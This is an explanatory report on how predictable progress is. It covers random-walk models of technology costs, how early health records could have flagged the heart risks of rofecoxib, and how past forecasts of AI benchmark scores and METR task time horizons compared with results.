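Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to plastics and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the latest six years of costs available at that date, assuming that the average of the five yearly changes would continue. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

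Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, y, changes by a fixed trend, μ, plus a random shock, n:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

The more traditional method fits a straight line through the log costs and treats a bad year as a temporary departure from it. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent, so forecasts start from the latest cost rather than from a fitted line. This made the random-walk forecasts more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

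Costs are far more erratic for some technologies than for others, with yearly shocks to log cost having a standard deviation of 0.02 for milk and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. To put all the forecast errors on one scale, Farmer and Lafond divided each by the size of the shocks in the same six years of data, and then by a factor that depends on the forecast horizon. If the model was right, the rescaled errors from every technology and horizon would follow the same Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal curve but has heavier tails because the forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks.

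Forecast errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but a model with independent shocks predicted squared errors about half as large as those observed. Farmer and Lafond instead assumed correlated noise, in which part of each year's shock carries over into the next. With a carry-over of 0.63, the model matched the errors at almost every horizon, and the pooled errors fitted the predicted curve about as well as data simulated from the model did.

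This success has two limits. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, whereas the individual cost records suggested about 0.25. Some of the extra error may therefore come from trends that changed, which the model would treat as correlated noise. They also decided which technologies to keep by looking at their whole records, which excluded nuclear power because its cost rose. A forecaster can't exclude technologies this way, because no one knows in advance which ones will stall.

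### Deriving the error

Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes in log cost and wants to predict the log cost t years from now. The forecast is the present log cost plus t times the average past change. Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, and assume for now that they are independent.

Over the next t years there will be t new shocks, each with variance s². The variances of independent shocks add up, so future noise contributes s²t.

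The forecaster also doesn't know the true trend. The average of m past changes has a variance of s²/m, and multiplying that average by t multiplies its variance by t². Ignorance of the trend therefore contributes s²t²/m. Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the contributions add:

error variance = s²(t + t²/m).

For a forecast ten years ahead from five past changes, the variance of the error is s²(10 + 20), or 30s². With 20 past changes it is s²(10 + 5), or 15s². Fifteen more years of measurement therefore halve the variance and reduce the typical error, its square root, by 29 percent. No record can bring the variance below 10s², because that part comes from future events.

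The table also includes results for correlated noise, calculated from Farmer and Lafond's more general formula with a carry-over of 0.63. The last column applies them to solar panels, for which s is about 0.15. An error of a factor of two means the actual cost is twice or half the forecast.

| Past yearly changes | Variance at ten years, independent shocks | Variance at ten years, correlated shocks | Typical error for solar panels, correlated shocks |
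|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30s² | 51s² | factor of 2.9 |
| 10 | 20s² | 35s² | factor of 2.4 |
| 20 | 15s² | 27s² | factor of 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 10s² | 18s² | factor of 1.9 |

Correlated noise raises the whole column, including the part that no record removes, but a longer record still cuts the variance by nearly half.

A long record helps much less at short horizons. For a forecast one year ahead, using 20 past changes instead of five cuts the variance only from 1.2s² to 1.05s². If shocks are independent, uncertainty about the trend adds as much variance as future shocks only when the forecast horizon is as long as the record.

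The formula assumes that the trend stays the same. If it drifted, forecasters would do better to discard old data. Farmer and Lafond tested this assumption by lengthening the record from four changes to 16, and forecast errors fell roughly as the formula predicts.

For estimating a steady trend, starting early matters more than measuring often. The average of the yearly changes depends only on the first and last costs, because the intermediate ones cancel. Quarterly data would turn five changes into 20, but each would have a quarter of the variance and the horizon would be 40 quarters instead of ten years, so the error variance would still be 30s². More frequent measurement does give a better estimate of s, and so of how wrong the forecast might be. With five changes, a 95 percent range has to extend about 2.8 estimated standard deviations either side of the forecast, compared with 2.1 for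 20 changes. Measuring more often can also average out measurement errors, which the formula ignores, and reveal a break in the trend sooner.

### Time or production as the guide

Under Moore's law, cost depends on time alone. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying airplane manufacture, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, again forecasting from past data only. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws, so how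 erratic a technology is matters more to a forecast than which law is used.

Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew in a straight line, at about 2.5 percent a year. The error therefore grows faster than in proportion to the forecast horizon, though it does not keep doubling at regular intervals as hurricane-track errors do. It was also large from the start, probably in part because the forecasts began on a fitted line rather than at the latest cost. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom in 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom in 2030.

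Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production usually grows exponentially, so time and cumulative production rise together. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that the two laws have the same error variance when production growth is perfectly steady. They tested the method on 51 products, assuming that the forecaster knew future production. Wright's law can outperform Moore's only if production has grown unevenly, which it seldom has.

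If production causes costs to fall, a government can lower them by buying more. But a record in which production grew steadily over time cannot show whether production was the cause. Similarly, the computing power used for AI has grown over time, so a smooth trend in test scores would not by itself show how much limiting computing power would slow progress.

### Expert forecasts of energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from models that used Moore's or Wright's law. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Meng told CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, that the models' central forecasts were also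 closer for five of the six technologies.

But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. The forecasts extended no more than ten years ahead, and the sample was small. One of the team cautioned in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by the Italian climate research center CMCC, that the sample covers one period and technologies whose costs are correlated. All six technologies benefited from the same policies, so their results are far from being six independent tests.

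Solar power suggests why experts were too cautious. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, after inflation. Yet the researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 percent fall in ten years. A formula isn't subject to that pressure. Farmer and Lafond's model, fitted to 33 yearly changes, predicted that solar panels would keep getting about 10 percent cheaper each year, with roughly a 5 percent chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

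Experts are sometimes too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. A trend model would not always have done better. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind costs fell much further than experts had predicted in 2015, and that the experts' new forecasts for 2050 were about 50 percent lower. According to Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, onshore wind costs had recently fallen by 35 to 46 percent for each doubling of experience, two to four times the long-term rate that a trend model would have extended.

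A new technology may have no cost trend to extend, leaving experts as the only source for a forecast. Experts seem to do better when asked about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate a technology's complexity and need for customization, and researchers then look up how fast costs fell for existing technologies of that type. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. The choice of model also matters more for new technologies. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that several defensible models gave materially different forecasts even with the same assumed learning rate.

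The Oxford researchers who did much of this work have since extended it from costs to the spread of technologies, as Lafond (2025) describes in *Forecasting technological progress*, a survey of their past decade of research. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 trillion kilowatt-hours a year in 2050. The top of this 90 percent range is 16 times the bottom, but they still conclude that even the most aggressive official scenarios are too pessimistic about solar, so a forecast with a wide range can be enough to correct a plan.

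### How much carries over to AI

Solar capacity is a favorable case even among cost data, because a watt means the same thing in every year of the record. Farmer and Lafond had to use some other units without adjusting for quality, such as a television set, which improved greatly. AI has no comparable record because evaluators replace their tests every year or two as the best systems reach the top scores.

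If nobody can link a new test to the old one, the record starts again. For a forecast three years ahead, the simple formula gives a variance of 3.9s² with ten past yearly changes and 7.5s² with two. Two yearly changes also provide almost no information about s, so the forecaster would barely know how uncertain the forecast was. Evaluators can recover part of the record by running new tests on old models. They can also use a unit that remains usable when the set of tasks changes, as the task time horizon is meant to.

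Farmer and Lafond could also trust their error ranges because they had checked them on dozens of technologies. AI offers many test scores, but a single new model can raise most of them together, so the scores provide far fewer independent checks. INET Oxford, the institute where Farmer and Lafond work, now has a program to collect data on how fast AI improves and spreads. The institute says the data and tools to understand technological change properly are still lacking.

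Rapid progress does not make dates easier to predict. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks, and for the fastest ones s was typically about 80 percent of the yearly trend. Dividing the typical error in log cost by the trend converts it roughly into years. With correlated noise, the forecast date for a threshold that the trend would reach in three years has a typical error of about 2.2 years with five past changes and about 1.9 years with 20. AI abilities may advance more smoothly than these costs did. If they don't, a longer record would do little to make the forecast date more precise for a threshold this close, and a government that waited for a better forecast would use up its lead time.

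## The painkiller rofecoxib: monitoring health records against waiting for reports

Drug safety allows a direct measurement of lead-time gain, which weather, epidemics and technology costs do not. Doctors' reports of suspected side effects and routine health records cover the same drugs in the same years, so researchers can take a known harm and check when each source would first have revealed it. They have done this repeatedly for rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx.

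Merck launched rofecoxib in May 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. More than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). Merck had tested it on more than 5,000 patients before the launch, but 11 of the 15 trials lasted less than six months. On September 30, 2004, the company withdrew it after a longer trial showed that it nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clots. *Comparing Time to Adverse Drug Reaction Signals in a Spontaneous Reporting Database* (Wahab, Pratt and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of heart disease in the United States alone.

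No one could have predicted the first of these cases from either source, because a pattern appears only after some patients have fallen ill. The lead times below therefore end when the drug was withdrawn from sale.

### Why doctors' reports missed the heart attacks

Most countries rely on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers notify an agency when they suspect a drug has caused an illness. Analysts look for a signal, meaning an association strong enough to meet a preset rule. One common measure divides the share of a drug's reports that mention the illness by the same share for all other drugs. Australia's regulator treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if it rests on three or more reports and passes a statistical test. By the end of 2003, the regulator had 650 reports about rofecoxib, of which 15 (2.3 percent) concerned heart attacks. The share for other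 drugs was about 0.4 percent, so the ratio was 5.25. Two years earlier, the ratio was already 2.11, but with only three reports it failed the statistical test.

Waiting for reports works best for rare and striking illnesses. When a 70-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor can think of many likelier causes than a painkiller, and so doesn't file a report. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined 2,422 reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib in the World Health Organization's international database. About 93 percent described heart attacks that happened before the drug's withdrawal but were reported only afterward, once the danger was in the news. US reports also followed publicity. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking preclinical off-targets*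 describes how, after a worrying trial appeared in 2000, reports from physicians stayed level while those from lawyers grew substantially.

Incident reports about AI could fail in the same way, because the victim of an ordinary-looking fraud has no more reason to suspect that the criminal used AI than a cardiologist had to suspect a painkiller.

### Testing the records as they accumulate

Health insurers and national health services record prescriptions and hospital stays whether or not anyone suspects a drug of causing harm. Analysts can therefore compare the number of heart attacks among a drug's users with the number they would expect, and repeat the comparison as new data arrive. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm, so analysts need a statistical test designed for repeated use.

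Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, tried such a test on past data from nine US health plans. In its usual form for counts of illnesses, the test calculates

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ),

where c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected if the drug is harmless. An alarm sounds when this passes a level chosen so that the whole series of looks, rather than each one, has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Suppose that level is 3.4. A drug that doubles the risk will reach it after about 18 cases, against nine expected. A drug that raises the risk by only a fifth will need about 220 cases, against 183 expected. Small increases in common illnesses can harm the most people, but they take the longest to detect.

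Brown and colleagues tested the method on five known drug harms, and it detected four of them, between 13 and 39 months after monitoring began. It raised no alarm for two negative controls, which are pairs of a drug and an illness with no known link. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a test that raised them 30 percent of the time would still have about an even chance of raising none in two tries. The method soon moved from old data to live monitoring. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes a US program that applied it every week to records from eight health plans after a new meningitis vaccine came into use.

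An even simpler approach is to count illnesses without tracking who took the drug. In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) kept a running total of how far monthly heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals exceeded their 1997–98 level. The total crossed its alarm line in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch, when admissions were 9 percent above expectation. That alarm may have been due to chance, because Brownstein and colleagues had set the line to produce one false alarm every 50 months on average, which implies about a 23 percent chance of one within the first 13 months of monitoring. The sustained rise in admissions began in November 2000 and lasted until the month after the drug's withdrawal. Rofecoxib can't have caused all of it. Americans filled about 25 million prescriptions for the drug in its peak year, enough to keep roughly two million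 people on it at a time if each prescription lasted a month. Even if the drug doubled their risk, that is too few people to account for the 18.5 percent increase in admissions that the study reports.

### Two designs in the Danish registers

In *Sequential Epidemiological Analyses of Real-World Data*, Abbasi, Lund and colleagues (2025) analysed Denmark's national health registers from the years when rofecoxib was on sale, as though the data were arriving live. They added six months of data at a time and repeated the analysis after each addition, using two study designs.

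The first, a case-time-control design, compares each heart attack patient's use of rofecoxib shortly before the attack with the same person's earlier use, so lasting differences between people, such as smoking, cancel out. A matching comparison among people who had no heart attack removes the effect of rising sales. This design gave a signal in the second six-month period, about 3.5 years before the withdrawal, with an odds ratio of 1.42. For an uncommon event, that means roughly a 42 percent higher risk.

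The second was a cohort design, which follows groups of patients forward in time and compares how many in each have heart attacks. It did not give a signal until period 7, about 15 months before the withdrawal. For the same country, drug and illness, the choice of design changed the lead time by more than two years.

The earlier signal was also much weaker evidence. Abbasi and colleagues chose the rule for declaring a signal ad hoc and did not correct for testing the data repeatedly. If analysts test growing data on a harmless drug ten times, each time at the usual 5 percent level, the drug will appear significantly harmful or protective at least once in about 19 percent of cases. This is lower than for ten independent tests because successive tests share most of their data. About half of these errors would be false alarms of harm, so monitoring 1,000 harmless pairs of drugs and illnesses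 this way could produce around 100 false alarms.

As more data came in, the case-time-control estimate fell to 1.12, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.27, which would not have counted as a signal under the study's rule. A comparison with celecoxib, a similar painkiller, showed no clear excess either, but studies have linked celecoxib to heart attacks too, which weakens the comparison as evidence of safety. Randomized trials have established the harm, so the first Danish alarm was correct. But an official with only the Danish data would have become less sure of the danger as the evidence grew.

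### Early estimates shrink

The same thing happened in other countries. Moslemzadeh and colleagues analyzed the records of British family doctors in two ways, first comparing patients only with themselves and then comparing them with matched patients. Wahab and colleagues used insurance claims from Australian veterans to compare the number of people whose heart attack came after their first rofecoxib prescription with the number whose heart attack came before it. The table shows these results alongside those from spontaneous reports, including the French series in *Was the thrombotic risk of rofecoxib predictible from the French Pharmacovigilance Database* (Sommet, Grolleau and colleagues, 2008). A ratio of 1 means no excess.

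| Source of data | First signal | Months before withdrawal | Ratio at first signal | Later ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European health records | Third quarter of 2000 | 48 | 4.5 | about 2 |
| Danish registers, case-time-control | Period 2 | about 42 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| UK records, patients against themselves | May 2001 | 40 | 3.94 | 1.83 |
| UK records, matched patients | May 2002 | 28 | 1.46 | 1.18 |
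| Australian claims | End of 2001 | 33 | 1.89 | 1.55 |
| French reports | End of 2001 | 33 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Australian reports | End of 2002 | 21 | 2.7 | 14.0 |
| WHO reports | Fourth quarter of 2004 | none | 2.9 | 40–45 |

The sizes are not comparable between rows because the UK figures include strokes and heart failure, the French ones cover arterial clots in general, and the WHO ratio is a cautious lower bound. The direction of change is more informative. Every estimate from health records fell after the first signal. Chance explains some of this, because an estimate is most likely to cross the alarm threshold when random error has raised it. Rising sales explain more of it in the UK self-comparison. When a drug is becoming more popular, patients are more likely to have taken it recently than a year ago, whether or not it harms them. Some of the fall may also be real, since doctors became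 more careful about prescribing rofecoxib after 2002. The Australian and WHO reporting ratios rose steeply, mostly because of publicity.

The lead-time gain from health records appears to range from nothing to four years. Patadia and colleagues put it at about four years, from the European signal in 2000 to the signal in the WHO database in late 2004. They acknowledge that delays in getting access to records could have shortened this by six to twelve months, and that their method did not correct for other differences between users and non-users. The WHO date is also doubtful. Their listed search terms do not include "myocardial infarction" on its own, the standard name for a heart attack, and Sommet and colleagues cite a 2001 study of the same database that already found more heart attack reports than expected.

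The French result, which suggests no gain over the Australian claims, is too favorable to spontaneous reports because Sommet and colleagues dated each case by when the patient fell ill and included reports that arrived as late as 2006. Some of the 2001 cases may therefore not have been reported until later. The Australian comparison, which used one country and dated its signals more consistently, gives a gain of about a year. This figure is approximate because Wahab and colleagues checked the reports only once a year. A gain of one to two years seems the most defensible estimate for rofecoxib, but researchers picked this drug because they knew it was harmful. Coste (2022), in the review *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, found no method that performed best across all drugs and outcomes, though limited evidence favored designs that compare patients with themselves.

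The value of a weak early signal depends on how many people are still taking the drug. If the harm from rofecoxib was proportional to the yearly US prescriptions that Brownstein and colleagues list, about 70 percent of it came in the last 3.5 years of sales and 22 percent in the last 15 months. Had the United States stopped sales on the day of the first Danish signal, it might have avoided 62,000 to 98,000 of the extra cases of heart disease. Waiting for the cohort design would have reduced that number to between 20,000 and 31,000. But a regulator who withdrew every drug on evidence as weak as the first signal would also remove many good ones, so the sensible response to such a signal is to start something inexpensive and reversible, such as a warning to doctors or a study to settle the question.

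### The warnings that already existed

Regulators already had a warning before almost all of these signals would have appeared. In June 2000, Merck gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5 percent of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1 percent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, as aspirin does. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, a far larger share than aspirin prevents.

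Regulators in Australia and elsewhere accepted the explanation anyway, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. They had some reason to hesitate before blaming the drug. VIGOR used twice the highest recommended dose for long-term use and had no placebo group. Neither early data from two placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's patients nor a pooled analysis of 23 trials showed excess cardiovascular risk. But Merck could have combined all its placebo-controlled trials, including unpublished ones, at the time. Joseph Ross and colleagues later did so, and HCPLive's *Vioxx Adverse Events May Have Been Identified Years Earlier* reports that they found cause for concern in the data available by December 2000 and a 35 percent higher risk of clots or death in the data available by June 2001.

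Nobody ordered a trial to find out whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) points out that the proof came "only by happenstance," from a trial of whether the drug prevented colon polyps. In that trial, 3.5 percent of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack or stroke, against 1.9 percent on placebo. Requiring a study might not have been enough. An editorial by Fontanarosa in the medical journal *JAMA* noted that manufacturers appeared to have completed fewer than half of the studies they had promised as a condition of approval. Doctors who read the VIGOR paper also had flawed evidence. Five years after its publication, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the journal's editors, reported inaccuracies in its data.

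The first substantial official response was a warning about heart attacks and strokes, added to the US label in April 2002. US prescriptions fell by 13 percent that year and 10 percent the next, so most use continued. Australian doctors did not receive the warning letter sent to American doctors. Advisers to the Australian regulator issued an alert in October 2003, but prescriptions in Australia kept rising until shortly before the drug was withdrawn.

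In 2008 the FDA created Sentinel, a monitoring system that held data on 178 million people by 2016, and reforms strengthened the agency's authority over labels and studies of drugs already on sale, according to BTW Media. For rofecoxib, the stronger authority would have mattered more than the monitoring. The FDA received the VIGOR result 13 months after the launch, but the label changed only 22 months after that, and the drug stayed on sale for 51 months after the FDA had the result. Monitoring health records could have helped to shorten those 51 months by testing the naproxen explanation against patients who took neither drug, but only if someone had been ready to act on the findings.

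## Forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Nobody scores AI forecasts the way the National Hurricane Center scores its storm-track forecasts, by checking the same quantity at the same horizons every year. The closest substitute for a curve of accuracy against horizon is a collection of numerical forecasts whose target dates have passed. These forecasts cover different quantities, and most were made about a year ahead.

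The oldest forecasts come from 2021, when the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked longer-range questions of experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. Around the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, surveyed 421 people about the year ahead, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results. The last two rows of the table concern METR's task time horizon. One extends the trend that Kwa, West and colleagues reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and the other is a January 2026 forecast that Cotra revisited in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

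| Quantity | Horizon | Starting value | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, for June 2022 | 10 months | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, for June 2025 | about 4 years | 6.9% | 52% | above 90% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | about 3 years | – | 2.3% chance | happened |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1 year | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 year | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
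| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 1 year | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 1 year | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 1 year | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | 1 year | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Task time horizon, long-run trend from April 2025 | 19 months | 1.8 hours | 13 hours | about 40 hours |
| Task time horizon, Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 | 11 months | 5 hours | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |

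The 2021 forecasters expected AI to solve about half of the MATH problems in 2025. Google's Minerva model did so in June 2022. A government that had planned on their forecast would have lost about three of its four years of lead time. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance and the AI experts gave it 8.6 percent, but AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

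Even over ten months, the forecast for MATH in the table was too low by a factor of four. The longest forecasts are also the oldest, and later forecasters may have learned from them, so differences in accuracy between short and long forecasts may not be due to length alone.

### The survey for the end of 2025

The survey's five tests cover skills that matter for AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the performance of the starting code provided and 1 matches that of human experts. Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, is the only one of the five that directly measures a dangerous ability.

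The weather forecasters' skill formula gives a rough comparison if the baseline is a forecast of no change. By this measure, the median forecast had 96 percent skill on FrontierMath, 94 percent on RE-Bench, 74 percent on OSWorld, 57 percent on Cybench and 23 percent on SWE-bench Verified. These figures are generous, since almost any forecast of improvement would have beaten that baseline. The SWE-bench Verified figure is low partly because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best score from 55 to 71.7 percent, leaving little further change to predict.

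Some of the forecasts' accuracy was probably luck. The RE-Bench outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could plausibly have scored higher. On OSWorld, the recorded outcome rose from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after the analysis came out, which doubled the forecasters' error.

Forecasters were further off on Cybench than on any other test. They expected AI to solve 62 percent of its hacking tasks, but it solved 82 percent. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their reasoning, some called the test hard without projecting from its past scores. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because these would draw attention to their models' ability to attack computer systems. Government testing would remove the second source of error, since the results would not depend on what companies chose to publish.

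The median forecast of revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure explains around 40 percent of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing faster than forecast, by a factor closer to 4.8.

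Forecasters also overestimated public concern, and their record on OpenAI's risk ratings was mixed. They were an unusual group, recruited mostly through X and a newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who did tended to predict higher test scores than the rest but were no more accurate. Even these forecasters underestimated hacking ability and revenue, so a panel of more skeptical officials might well have underestimated them by more.

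### How METR measures the task time horizon

Kwa and colleagues wanted a measure that would outlast any single test, so they used the time people need to complete a task as the scale. Of their 170 tasks, 66 are single steps in a software developer's work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take one minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven are the RE-Bench problems, which they rated at eight hours each.

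Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no timings. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times.

For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of length t:

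p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives 0.5, so h is the task time horizon at 50 percent success. The slope β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent, which implies a β of roughly 0.86 with natural logarithms. A system with a horizon of two hours would complete 80 percent of 24-minute tasks, 64 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour tasks.

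A model's time horizon is an average over tasks that vary greatly in difficulty for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest.

Time horizons also depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix faults in METR's own software. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The original method also ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

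### Doubling times and their revisions

The task time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days over the whole period, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240. They noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), have all been shorter. METR (2026) recalculated the doubling time when it introduced version 1.1 of its task set in January 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for METR's latest update, in November 2026.

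| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt | first eight months of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, version 1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, version 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | recent models | about 110 days | 10 times |

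The change from 109 to 89 days came entirely from the new task set. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who used the new figure would have expected 17-fold growth in a year instead of tenfold.

Equal proportional increases in human task time may not be equally difficult for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming a straight-line relationship. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons before 2025 may have been fast because systems were crossing this easier range. That can't explain the growth since o3, because o3 was already past it.

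### How far the trend could be trusted

The long-run trend was fairly accurate at first. During 2025, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached the predicted task length one to three months early, according to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*.

The error then grew. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a doubling time of 207 days predicts tasks of about 13 hours by November 2026. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. The old trend would not have reached that level for another 11 months.

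Kwa and colleagues also made a longer-term forecast of when AI would reach a task time horizon of one working month (167 hours). Their range ran from mid-2028 to mid-2031. That threshold is about two doublings from 40 hours. AI would reach it around mid-2027 at the most recent doubling time and in early 2028 at the original one, both before the range begins. The forecast will probably be too late by at least several months, and perhaps by years.

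Extrapolating from the 2024 models alone, with their doubling time of 143 days, would have given about 31 hours for November 2026, much closer to the result than the forecast from six years of data. Using more years of data is normally an advantage, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs. In early 2025, the estimate from the 2024 models also depended on only a handful of models, and few forecasters would have put much confidence in it.

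### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. On January 14, 2026, she forecast that the longest task time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The best system then had a time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20 percent chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above about 40.

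Five weeks later, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative, because ten more months of progress would almost certainly bring more than one doubling. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

Cotra's second forecast now looks too high. If the November level of about 40 hours keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be around 50 hours at the end of December, roughly twice her first forecast and half her second. The comparison is rough, because METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Still, someone who has just underestimated progress can easily overcorrect after one noisy measurement, and the February estimate that prompted Cotra's fourfold revision had a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

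### When the trend itself changes

One way to get a longer record is to join many short ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks is spread. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the resulting scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

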